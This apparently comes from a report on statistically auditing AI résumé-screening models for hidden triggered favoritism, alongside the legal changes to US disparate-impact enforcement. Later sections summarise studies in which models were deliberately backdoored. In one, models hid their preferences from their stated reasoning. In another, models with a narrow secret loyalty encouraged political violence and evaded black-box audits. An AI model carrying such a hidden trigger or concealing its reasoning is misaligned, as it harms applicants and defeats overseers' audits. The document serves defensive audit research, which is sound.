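The distinction between intent and effect has become much more important since April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. In the order, quoted in Reed Smith's *DOJ shifts stance on disparate impact*, he objected that disparate-impact liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. He also told the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and the EEOC then dropped the theory from their civil-rights work.

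An executive order can't amend Title VII. In February 2026, the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether the disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the agency interpreted them. The office replied on 9 June that they were not.

The Office of Legal Counsel's main argument is that nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so an employer that fears a lawsuit may discriminate by adjusting its decisions until the racial totals look right. The office cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was illegal discrimination because the city had no strong basis for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case. The office concludes from this that disparate impact is constitutional only as a way of exposing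 probable intentional discrimination.

The office would change all three steps of a claim. Job requirements would be presumed valid, and an employer would only need to show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose. When filing the lawsuit, plaintiffs would have to identify the practice and give plausible facts showing that it caused the gap. They would also have to prove that their alternative works equally well, taking its cost into account.

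This reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the Supreme Court accepted that the employer had no discriminatory intent but still ruled for the workers. The office replies that the finding of no intent was doubtful, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. That may be true, but the Court didn't give it as a reason for its ruling. In the 1991 Act, Congress also required employers to prove business necessity, which sounds like a stricter test than convenience. But the Supreme Court has warned that liability based on statistics alone could push employers towards quotas, and in 2026 it narrowed a similar rule in voting law, so it could eventually adopt some version of the office's argument.

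The stricter rule on causation would matter most for triggered favoritism, because an applicant usually can't identify a hidden trigger without the vendor's records, and she can't demand those records until a court has allowed her case to proceed. The weaker business-necessity test would matter less, because even the office accepts liability for arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to the job. A secret bonus for astronomy club members seems arbitrary in this way, though a vendor could argue that astronomy shows an aptitude for numbers.

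Lawyers disagree about whom the opinion binds. National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds all federal agencies, while Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC, which asked for it. They agree that it isn't a court ruling. The opinion also doesn't cover age discrimination, which falls under a separate law. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under that law since 2005, although two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants can't bring them.

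The EEOC has since been removing the rules and data that support disparate-impact cases. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency withdrew two documents on 30 June. In October, it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026). In July, it proposed ending the annual reports in which large employers give the race and sex of their workers (EEOC, 2026), and commissioners voted 2–1 to end them on 8 December (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026). Those reports cover employees, not applicants, so they could not have shown a screening model's selection rates, but they helped the agency decide which employers to look at.

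The EEOC is moving to withdraw the four-fifths rule. According to National Law Review, the agency's published schedule projected a final rule in November 2026 to rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. No final rule seems to have appeared by early December. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has already removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations.

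Repeal would remove the threshold from the EEOC's rules, but it wouldn't change the statute or prevent analysts from calculating the ratio. Significance tests have a more secure place in federal law, because the Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination.

### Private lawsuits and state law

Applicants can still sue under Title VII without the government's support. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the DOJ's opinion leaves private claims and state law in place. But private plaintiffs have to pay for statisticians and find the other affected applicants themselves, both of which the EEOC could formerly do for them. Judges may also be persuaded by the opinion's reasoning, even though they don't have to follow it.

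Several states have moved in the opposite direction. California's regulations on automated decision systems, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to screening software and require employers to keep the relevant data for four years. New Jersey's civil-rights agency adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, bans employers from using AI in hiring if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. New York City also requires bias audits of some hiring tools, as a later section explains. California and Massachusetts have their own laws on reporting workforce make-up, but as Jackson Lewis points out, these build largely on the federal categories that the EEOC is abandoning.

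National employers therefore have mixed incentives. Checking selection rates by race could help them defend a case in Illinois, but if they change a model because of the results, applicants who lose by the change could claim intentional discrimination. Bloomberg Government reports that the federal opinion has complicated decisions about whether to continue such testing. Removing a bonus for an irrelevant club should carry little of this risk, since the employer can give a reason unrelated to race or sex. But an employer that stops comparing selection rates loses one of its few chances to notice such a bonus, at least when the club is large and most of its members belong to one group.

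## How many test applications a rare trigger requires

Group pass rates can hide a rare preference because few applications contain the trigger. A correspondence test avoids this problem by comparing two versions of the same application. But if both versions contain the trigger, or neither does, the test can't detect the preference however many pairs the auditor submits.

### Why the bonus cancels out

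The argument has three premises:

1. The two applications in a pair differ only in the details the auditor chose to vary, such as the name.
2. The trigger isn't one of those details, so it appears in both applications or in neither.
3. The model adds the same bonus, d, wherever the trigger appears.

Let a and b be the scores the two versions would get without the bonus, and let T be 1 if the résumé contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The difference between the two scores is:

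(a + dT) − (b + dT) = a − b

The difference within each pair doesn't include the bonus, so neither does the average difference. More pairs only make the estimate of the name's effect more precise, so the 24,024 pairs that Gao and colleagues gave each model are no better than 24 for finding the Orrery Society bonus.

In a field experiment on human recruiters, one résumé might mention the society while the other doesn't. But random assignment pairs the society with each kind of name equally often, so the bonus still cancels on average and only adds noise.

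The third premise can fail. Suppose scores are capped at 100, and a model gives a résumé 90 under a man's name and 84 under a woman's. If the résumé mentions the society, both versions score 100 and the six-point gap disappears. A pass mark can have the opposite effect. If the pass mark is 70, scores of 50 and 44 both fail, but the bonus raises them to 75 and 69, so only one passes. In both cases the bonus distorts a gap that the names had already created, so the auditor would draw a wrong conclusion about names and learn nothing about the society. If the names make no difference to the score, neither the cap nor the pass mark creates a gap.

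Chen and Xiao avoided the ceiling in their Australian study by writing résumés that met only 80% to 90% of the desirable criteria. This is good practice for measuring the effect of a cultural cue, but it also removes one of the few ways a hidden bonus could disturb the results.

### A trigger that helps only one group

The bonus doesn't cancel if the trigger works only in combination with the detail the auditor changes. Suppose mentioning the society adds d points to a man's score and nothing to a woman's, and applicants' names have no other effect. The average gap is then d among pairs that mention the society and zero among the rest. If a share p of the pairs mention it, the average gap over all pairs is pd.

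Scores also vary for other reasons. Let s be the standard deviation of the differences between paired scores, so that the average over n pairs has a standard error of s/√n. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the true average has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, as the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). The 2.8 consists of the 1.96 needed for significance and another 0.84, which puts four results in five above that line. Setting pd equal to 2.8s/√n and solving for n gives:

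n = 7.84 s² / (pd)²

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a more general version for comparing two language models on the same questions. The same math applies to comparing two names on the same résumé.

Because the formula squares the prevalence, a trigger that is a tenth as common requires 100 times as many pairs. If the bonus equals s, the auditor needs 784 pairs at a prevalence of 10%, 78,400 at 1% and 7.84 million at 0.1%. The last figure would take 15.7 million prompts, which is large but not impossible. Young and Matthews cite two audits of language models, one with 750,000 prompts and the other with 14.8 million.

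Suppose the Orrery Society bonus helps only men and s is 5 points. The bonus is 25 points and the prevalence is five in 10,000, so the average gap is 0.0125 points and the test needs about 1.25 million pairs. The company receives 10,000 applications a year, so it would take 125 years to receive that many different résumés.

Even then, the result would be hard to interpret. It would look like a tiny general preference for men, and the average would not show that a few résumés had gained 25 points each. Ordinary name effects could also hide it. In the Japanese study described earlier, female first names raised scores by 0.16 points out of ten, an effect more than 100 times as large on the same scale.

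A trigger that helps both groups, but one more than the other, is harder still to detect with a name test. In Gelman's example, the effect is 15 in one group and 25 in the other, and detecting the difference between the groups takes 16 times as many observations as detecting the average effect of 20. If only one group benefits, detecting the difference takes the same number of observations as detecting the average effect.

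A changed name may also fail to activate the trigger. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) tested whether models could infer a user's race from prompts. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time when the prompt stated their race, but only 8.6% to 35.6% of the time when the only clue was a name. For LLaMA-3.1, the range for names was 4.7% to 11.2%. If a trained-in trigger depends on what the model infers about the applicant, and a name leads to that inference one time in ten, the average gap shrinks tenfold and the required number of pairs rises a hundredfold. This problem wouldn't arise if the trigger were a line of code that checks first names against a list.

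### Looking for one large difference

Averaging is a poor way to find a large but rare bonus. An auditor can instead examine the differences one by one and pick out any too large to be noise.

Testing a model on randomly chosen applications can reveal a triggered preference only if at least one application contains the trigger. If a fraction p of applications contain it, the chance that n randomly chosen ones all lack it is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small and falls to 5% when np is about 3. About 3/p applications therefore give a 95% chance of including the trigger, or roughly 300 at a prevalence of 1% and 3,000 at 0.1%.

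Statisticians call this the rule of three and often use it in reverse. If something never happens in 3,000 trials, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to safety tests of AI models, where ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 trials without a failure. The trials have to be roughly independent, and the test inputs have to resemble those the model will receive in use.

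The auditor must also account for the number of comparisons. At the usual 5% level, 3,000 pairs would produce about 150 false alarms. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5%, the auditor should flag only differences larger than about 4.3s, assuming the noise follows a normal curve. With a bonus equal to s, a triggered pair would exceed that threshold only about once in 2,000 times. The bonus would have to be slightly more than 5s to give an 80% chance of flagging a particular triggered pair.

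| Prevalence of the trigger | Pairs needed to detect the average gap, if the bonus equals s | Applications needed for a 95% chance of including the trigger | Threshold for flagging one difference among that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 784 | 30 | 3.1s |
| 1% | 78,400 | 300 | 3.8s |
| 0.1% | 7,840,000 | 3,000 | 4.3s |
| 0.05% | 31,360,000 | 6,000 | 4.5s |

The second and third columns aren't directly comparable, because a bonus equal to s is too small for the outlier search to find. With a bonus of 5s and a prevalence of 0.1%, averaging takes over 300,000 pairs and the outlier search takes about 3,000.

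The men-only Orrery bonus is 5s. If the company ran all 10,000 applications from a year under both a man's and a woman's name, the sample would include all five members. The threshold would be about 23 points, and the chance that at least one of the five crosses it would be over 99%. An employer with access to the scores could realistically run this test, although privacy rules may limit what it can do with real applications.

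Donoho and Jin (2004) worked out the general theory of such searches in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*. When the affected share of n results is well below 1/√n, a sum or average can't reveal it, which agrees with the formula above. Looking at the largest result works well when the effects are very rare and large. Large here means about √(2 log n) standard deviations, or 4.0 for 3,000 results, which is a little below the stricter threshold in the table.

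Donoho and Jin also studied a method for the cases in between, called higher criticism. It counts how many results exceed each of many thresholds and compares the counts with what chance would produce. One of their simulations had a million results, of which 1,000 had an effect of about two standard deviations. None of the 1,000 would stand out individually. But about 22 unaffected results should exceed 4.1 standard deviations, and the affected ones would add about 21 more, nearly doubling the count. To use this method on a screening model, the auditor would need to know how often ordinary differences are that extreme, and could estimate this from pairs with two men's names.

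None of this helps detect the original Orrery bonus, which goes to men and women alike and so cancels in every name-swapped pair. The auditor needs a comparison in which it doesn't cancel, such as the model's score minus a recruiter's rating of the same application. Those differences will be much noisier than the differences within name-swapped pairs. If their standard deviation is 12 points, nearly 190 of 10,000 ordinary applications will score at least 25 points above the recruiter's rating, along with two or three of the five that mention the society. Someone would then have to read about 190 files to find what two or three of them have in common.

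### Random noise and consistent quirks

The required number of pairs depends on s², and some of that variation is random noise between runs. The amount of noise differs a lot between products. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) scored identical résumés repeatedly and found a standard deviation close to zero for some models, but 29.5% of the average score for one model on an underqualified applicant's résumé.

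Repeating the scoring and averaging the results reduces this kind of noise. In Miller's formula, the variance of a paired difference is:

s² = ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²) / K

σ_A² and σ_B² are the random variances of the two scores, K is the number of times the auditor scores each version, and ω² is the part that stays the same on every run. Suppose σ_A² + σ_B² is 16 and ω² is 9, so that s is 5 when each version is scored once. Scoring each version four times reduces s to 3.6, but no number of repeats can bring it below 3. The four repeats cut the number of pairs needed for the average by about half but quadruple the scorings per pair, so the auditor would do better to spend the money on new résumés.

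The fixed part comes from a model's consistent reactions to wording and layout. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) reports a test using 102 invented candidate profiles, each presented in five ways, such as bullet points, paragraphs or text with the kind of damage that file conversion causes. Automated checks confirmed that the facts stayed the same. The models scored each résumé separately, and the researchers then compared pairs of candidates. With the better prompt format for each of six small open models, rewriting changed which candidate came out ahead in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons. These figures overstate how often a clearly better candidate would lose, because a fifth of the comparisons were between equally qualified candidates, where a tiny change in score is enough to change the result.

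Such quirks mostly cancel when only the name changes, because both versions have the same wording. They cause more trouble when the auditor adds or removes a club, since any new line can shift the score a little. Repeated scoring will confirm that shift rather than remove it. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found the same problem in over 100,000 automated scorings of student essays. Averaging two runs made a model's scores fairly consistent, but more runs didn't make them as accurate as human marks. To separate a real bonus from a quirk, the auditor should put the same club into several differently worded résumés.

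Extreme differences are also more common than a normal curve predicts. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had four models write nearly a million summaries of invented résumés under names suggesting different races and sexes. The average effect of a name on the tone of the summaries was close to zero, but some individual differences were large. When changing the name produced an extreme difference, rerunning the model with the same name also produced one in 72% to 88% of cases. Most of the extreme differences therefore came from résumés whose summaries varied widely in tone under any name.

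In a further test, two models scored the original résumés for fit on a ten-point scale under eight different names. The highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart in 5.4% of cases with one model and 8.1% with the other. Two points is nearly as much as the Orrery bonus, even though there was no planted trigger. An auditor who relied on the 4.3s threshold could therefore get dozens of false alarms from 3,000 pairs. Rerunning 50 flagged pairs 20 times each to check them would take only 2,000 scorings.

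### When the auditor sees only decisions

Many auditors can see only whether an application led to a rejection or an interview. The difference within a pair is then 1, 0 or −1, and a 25-point bonus looks the same as a 2-point bonus. No single difference can stand out, so the simple outlier search no longer works.

The averaging method still works. When the average gap is small, s² is roughly the share of pairs in which the two versions get different decisions. The standard analysis, McNemar's test, uses only those pairs. Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2016), in *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies*, provide sample-size calculations for this design, using data from an audit of how misdemeanor arrest records affect job applications.

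In the audit by Gao and colleagues, that share ranged from 2.3% for Gemma-4-31B (547 pairs) to 15% for Llama-3.1-8B (3,643 pairs). With 24,024 pairs, the audit therefore had an 80% chance of detecting an average gap as small as about 0.3 percentage points for Gemma and 0.7 for Llama. Detecting a trigger that worked only with white names, appeared in 0.1% of profiles and always turned a rejection into an interview would require about 180,000 pairs with Gemma and 1.2 million with Llama. The Orrery bonus changes the decision only for résumés that would otherwise score between 45 and 69. If 30% of résumés are in that range, the required number of pairs rises about elevenfold for both models.

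Most changes in score also leave the decision unchanged. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that marked 435 exam scripts four times. The total scores of about half the scripts differed between runs, but only 23 scripts (5.3%) changed between pass and fail. Those 23 averaged 19.88 out of 40, just below the pass mark of 20.

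An auditor who can submit many versions could recover some of the lost information. If a résumé passes under a man's name and fails under a woman's, the auditor could remove qualifications from the man's version one at a time until it also fails. A borderline résumé should fail almost immediately, while one with a 25-point bonus would still pass after several removals. This takes perhaps ten extra submissions per suspicious pair. At Gemma's rate of disagreement, about 70 of 3,000 pairs would need checking.

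### A trigger that works only sometimes

A bonus might appear on only some runs, either because the model's output is partly random or because someone designed it that way to make it harder to catch. If a trigger works with probability q, the average gap is pqd, and the number of pairs required is multiplied by 1/q². The outlier search requires 3/(pq) applications instead of 3/p. Detecting a trigger that works one time in five therefore takes 25 times as many pairs using the average, but only five times as many applications using the search. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the search requires 15,000 applications instead of 3,000.

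When the trigger is unknown, scoring 15,000 different résumés once is better than scoring 3,000 five times, because repeating a résumé that doesn't contain the trigger can't reveal it. Repeats are needed once the auditor suspects a particular club, and 14 runs then give a 95% chance of seeing the bonus at least once. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) shows why a single run isn't enough. A small Google model gave unsafe responses about 5.5% of the time when researchers repeated fixed prompts, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the output.

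Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so can change the model's behaviour and turn random variation into fixed quirks. Lowering it in a screening audit could also hide a trigger that works only at the employer's normal temperature.

### When the test résumés never contain the trigger

These figures assume that the trigger appears as often in the test résumés as in real applications. If researchers write the résumés themselves, they may never include the trigger, and then no sample would be large enough to detect the preference.

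The number of model calls can greatly overstate how many chances a trigger had to appear. The nearly one million summaries in the study by Nghiem and colleagues came from 1,073 résumés, which the researchers built from job histories and standard task descriptions, leaving no obvious place for a trigger such as a small astronomy club. Chen and Xiao made 620 versions of 20 Australian résumés, which gives only 20 chances to include any trigger in the part they didn't vary. Reusing résumés also makes the results less independent. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. With an increase that large, an auditor needs nine times as many observations for the same precision.

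Some methods estimate the risk of failures that testers haven't seen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful answer, then extrapolated from the ten most dangerous prompts to a much larger number. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the real ones, and it needs some prompts that come close to causing the failure. A coded rule that responds only to the club's exact name produces no such near misses, though a trained-in bonus that extends to similar clubs might.

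Real applications contain the trigger, but perhaps too rarely for outcome statistics to be useful. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted the same gap in groups of different sizes and detected it in about 9% of runs when the group had five members and 95% when it had 120. For groups too small to test, the paper recommends examining how the decision procedure works, which features it uses and what records show about the organization's practices.

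An auditor who suspects a particular cue can put it in one résumé of every pair. That raises p to 1, and the formula gives 7.84 s²/d² pairs. For a 25-point bonus with s at 5 points, that is less than one pair, so ten pairs with different wording would be plenty.

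## Searching for a trigger that nobody has named

An auditor who doesn't already suspect the Orrery Society has to search for the trigger. Possible triggers can come from a list of people, a list of details, a language model's guesses or real applications.

### People who might benefit

Somebody has to plant a hidden preference, so the auditor can start with the people who could have done it. At a vendor, they include founders, engineers and investors. At an employer, they include senior managers and anyone who can edit the settings. The auditor lists details that these people's relatives and friends would probably put in an application, such as schools, clubs, home towns and former employers. The auditor then adds each detail to ten ordinary résumés, and adds a similar detail with no connection to the company to ten matching ones. For 50 people with 20 details each, this takes 20,000 scorings,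 which is a small job for software.

The method can find a trigger only if it is on the list, works on its own and is active in the vacancy the auditor tests. If an engineer sold the bonus to a stranger, the stranger's club wouldn't be on the list. Even a large gap wouldn't prove that anyone intended it.

### Testing every combination

A factorial design can reveal a trigger that needs several details at once, such as the earlier combination of fencing, a 2019 degree and Lisbon, which testing one detail at a time would miss. The auditor chooses a few attributes, decides which values each can take, and generates a résumé for every combination of values. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 2^10, or 1,024, résumés. Only about one real applicant in 8,000 would have all three details, but one in eight of these résumés does, because each attribute is present in half of them. The auditor then fits a formula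 that assigns points to each attribute and looks for combinations that the model scores far above the formula's prediction.

In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) ran a factorial audit of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that a large European freelance marketplace was using. They generated 10,800 profiles of web developers, varying skills, experience, pay, platform reputation, education and names. They also wrote 16 project descriptions, varying the recruiter's name, firm size and working conditions. The model scored all 172,800 pairings three times on a ten-point scale, and its scores differed between runs for only 2.48% of pairings.

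A sum of points for each attribute explained 90% of the variation in scores. Too little experience lowered a candidate's score by 2.25 points, no reputation on the platform lowered it by 1.2, and the wrong skills lowered it by 0.7. Female and Arabic-sounding names changed the average score by 0.002 points or less.

The effect of a name depended on the rest of the profile. A man with an Arabic-sounding name who matched the project perfectly scored 0.026 points lower than a man with a European name. Inexperience lowered his score by 0.071 points less than it did for the man with a European name, but having no reputation lowered it by 0.068 points more. These differences are tiny, but a test that only compared average scores would have missed them. In a separate ranking task, the model relied more on candidates' social and demographic details.

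The audit also provides some evidence against a large hidden bonus for a common combination of the listed attributes. A more flexible statistical model that could detect such combinations explained 93% of the variation, only slightly more than the simple sum. But the profiles didn't vary clubs, hobbies or home towns, so the audit could not have found a bonus for the Orrery Society.

### Forty attributes in nine résumés

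Factorial designs quickly become too large. With 40 yes-or-no attributes, there are 2^40 combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. Most of them are unnecessary if the trigger involves only two or three attributes. Forty attributes form 780 pairs, each with four yes-or-no settings, for a total of 3,120. They also form 9,880 triples, each with eight settings, for a total of 79,040.

One résumé tests many of these at once, because it fixes all 40 attributes and therefore contains one setting of each of the 780 pairs. A covering array is a set of tests that includes every setting of every pair at least once. Covering arrays of higher strength do the same for triples or larger groups. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, describe their use in software testing, where most faults seem to come from interactions between a few inputs. Here is an array for four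 attributes:

| Résumé | Orrery Society | Fencing | Lisbon | 2019 degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four settings. The full factorial design would need 16 résumés.

For pairs of yes-or-no attributes, mathematicians know the exact minimum. The number of tests needed for k attributes is the smallest n for which

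C(n − 1, ⌈n/2⌉) ≥ k

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌈n/2⌉ is half of n, rounded up. Eight résumés can cover at most C(7, 4) = 35 attributes, and nine can cover C(8, 5) = 56. Forty attributes therefore need exactly nine résumés. *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays* (Choi, Kim and Oh, 2011) gives an equivalent formula.

It is easy to see why nine are enough. Leave all 40 attributes out of the first résumé. Then put each attribute into five of the other eight, using a different set of five for each. There are 56 such sets, so there are enough for 40 attributes. Take any two attributes:

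- Both are absent from the first résumé.
- Both are present in at least two of the others, because two sets of five can't fit into eight résumés without overlapping.
- Each appears at least once without the other, because the two sets are the same size but not identical.

For triples, the exact minimum is unknown, but Choi and colleagues quote bounds of 18 and 26 résumés for 40 attributes. *FairSense* (2025) uses the same idea to choose which settings of a machine-learning system to simulate for fairness problems. In its example, 12 configurations cover every pair of ten yes-or-no parameters, although the theorem shows that six would be enough.

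The number of résumés needed grows so slowly with the number of attributes that 17 could cover every pair among 10,000 clubs. But each résumé after the first would then list over 5,000 clubs. Even with only 40 attributes, the eight non-empty résumés would list an average of 25 attributes each. The auditor can make the résumés more realistic by turning each attribute into a choice between two similar details, such as chess or bridge.

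Covering arrays are much less useful if the scores are noisy. Two attributes may appear together in only two of the nine résumés, so the auditor has very little data on each pair. The résumés also differ in many ways at once, so the model's ordinary reactions to each attribute add up. If each attribute moves the score two points up or down, the scores of the eight non-empty résumés will have a standard deviation of about six points, even without any trigger or random noise. That variation would hide a 5-point bonus, though a 25-point bonus might still be visible.

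Nine scores also wouldn't usually show which pair was responsible. If each of the eight non-empty résumés scores either high or low, there are only 256 possible patterns for 780 pairs, so some pairs must produce the same pattern. *Constrained Detecting Arrays* (2021) is part of a line of work on designs that can also identify the faulty combination. A simpler solution is to repeat the array with 50 different underlying résumés, assigning the attributes to new columns each time. That takes only 450 scorings.

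Repeating the tests doesn't help if the trigger isn't among the 40 attributes. The software-testing evidence also concerns accidental faults, whereas someone hiding a preference could choose a combination of any size, including one larger than the array covers. Covering every setting of every group of 20 attributes would take at least 2^20 (about a million) résumés.

### Choosing each test from earlier results

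Adaptive querying means using the model's earlier outputs to choose the next inputs. In the simplest version, the auditor puts 10,000 club names into 500 résumés, 20 in each. If one résumé scores about 25 points higher than the others, the auditor splits its 20 clubs in half and tests again. The auditor finds the club after at most five splits. This assumes that the trigger works alone, that the bonus is large compared with the noise, and that the club is among the 10,000.

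Arcuschin and colleagues, whose results on sex, race and Spanish appear earlier, also automated the choice of candidate triggers. Their program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and shows three from each group to a language model, which suggests what might influence a decision. The language model then writes instructions for adding each suggested detail to an application and for removing it. A further check discards edits that also change something else, which removed 42% of the suggested concepts. The program tests the remaining concepts on about 200 applications and doubles the number at each stage. It stops testing a concept early if the concept has a clear effect or is unlikely to show one, which saves about a third of the queries.

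To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favor or penalize certain applicants and to keep this out of its stated reasoning. The program detected 34 of the 40 hidden preferences. It missed the other six because it discards any concept that the model often cites as a reason, and it counted ordinary financial reasoning as such citations. An auditor looking for triggered favoritism should leave that step out, because a model might openly cite an applicant's club membership as a strength and still give it far too many points.

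The program can detect only preferences that the language model suggests. The model bases its suggestions on 30 applications, and the chance that any of the 30 mentions the Orrery Society is about 1.5%. The model might suggest hobby clubs in general, but testing other clubs wouldn't reveal a bonus tied to one exact name. An employer could improve the odds by adding every club name from a year's applications to the list of concepts.

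Other adaptive methods reduce the cost of measuring a gap that the auditor has already chosen. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, measured how much better a model ranks people or texts from one group than from another. The auditor starts with a large pool of texts with known correct answers and known groups, and proceeds as follows:

1. Query the model on a small, balanced sample.
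2. Train two small stand-in models that roughly reproduce its answers so far, one with the largest possible gap between the groups and the other with the smallest.
3. Query the real model on the texts where the stand-ins disagree most.
4. Repeat until the largest and smallest possible gaps are close together.

In a test on online comments, this took 144 queries to estimate the gap to within 0.02, compared with 5,956 for ordinary balanced sampling. The other test used GPT-4.1-mini to guess people's occupations from short biographies, and compared men with women. The method needed 340 queries instead of 1,748, but it did worse than ordinary sampling for roughly the first 100, probably because the stand-ins were so different from GPT-4.1-mini.

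The method found known or suspected gaps between named groups with less testing, but Hartmann and colleagues state that it is not meant to find the worst failure. It would probably be bad at finding rare triggers, because much of the reduction in testing comes from skipping texts that would hardly change the estimated gap, and the five applications that mention the Orrery Society hardly affect any gap between large groups.

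### Deleting lines from real applications

The methods described so far require someone to propose the trigger. A deletion test starts from real applications, some of which may already contain it:

1. Find applications that the model scored much higher than a recruiter did, and score them again to rule out random noise.
2. Divide each one into elements, such as a job, a degree or a club.
3. Remove one element at a time and score each shortened version.
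4. If removing an irrelevant element causes a large drop, add that element to other résumés and compare it with a similar one.

The earlier comparison with recruiters' ratings left about 190 suspiciously high-scoring applications, two or three of which mentioned the Orrery Society. Testing all 40 elements in each application would take about 7,600 scorings. A person reading the 190 files might never notice the club, but removing the mention of it would lower an application's score by 25 points. An employer without recruiters' ratings could test all 2,004 applicants who passed, which would take about 80,000 scorings.

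Most of the large drops would have innocent explanations, since removing a degree or a relevant job should lower the score. Someone would still need to decide which drops make sense for the job. Grouping the results by element would help, because a 25-point drop for the same small club in two or three applications would be hard to explain.

Deletion tests also work for combinations. If a bonus requires fencing, a 2019 degree and Lisbon, removing any one of the three cancels it, so the auditor sees three unexplained drops. The test fails if either of two details is enough to trigger the bonus, because the other remains after one is removed. It also fails if the résumé mentions the triggering detail twice and the auditor removes only one mention. Deleting a single line can't remove a writing style that the model prefers, and a cap on scores can hide part of a drop.

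The method also works only if a beneficiary has already applied. The auditor needs to be able to resubmit edited applications under the original conditions, in case the trigger depends on the vacancy or the date. There seems to be no published trial of deletion tests on a hiring model with a planted trigger, although Arcuschin and colleagues used similar edits.

### An audit of models with a secret loyalty

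The closest experiment to an audit for triggered favouritism used chat models. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, created models that secretly favoured a particular politician. If a user expressed extreme views and wanted to do something that would help this politician, the model encouraged them, even towards violence. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. The researchers built three versions from Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

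The behaviour appeared in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of 200 test conversations designed to activate it. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme views, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. On ordinary requests, the models' outputs were almost the same as the original models'.

The researchers then tried five fixed techniques for exposing the loyalty through black-box access. They asked the model directly, wrote the start of its answer, or wrote the start of its supposedly private notes. They also had it continue a text outside the usual chat format, or let it write both sides of the conversation. For each technique, they ran ten prompts three times each, which gave 30 responses per model at each level of knowledge. They checked by hand every response that an automated judge flagged.

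| What the auditor knew | Detection rate across techniques and model sizes |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| When the loyalty activates, but not whom it favours | 0% |
| Whom it favours, but not when it activates | 0% to 17% |

The highest rate, 17% (five of 30 responses), came from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly. A result of zero out of 30 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, but the overall pattern is fairly convincing because all five techniques failed on all three models at three levels of knowledge. Knowing the beneficiary helped more than knowing the activation condition, which is some reason to start an audit with a list of people.

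Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. Petri couldn't reliably distinguish the altered models from the originals until it knew both the politician and the activation condition. Once it knew both, it elicited the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its 20 conversations with each altered model. But the unaltered 1.5-billion-parameter model also gave answers that looked loyal to the politician in 70% of its conversations, so an auditor without a clean model for comparison could easily have wrongly concluded that it had been altered.

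An auditor could repeat this test for every plausible beneficiary and condition. Testing 100 beneficiaries under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 100,000 conversations, many of which would need checking. The researchers consider this brute-force search too expensive and recommend narrowing the list first.

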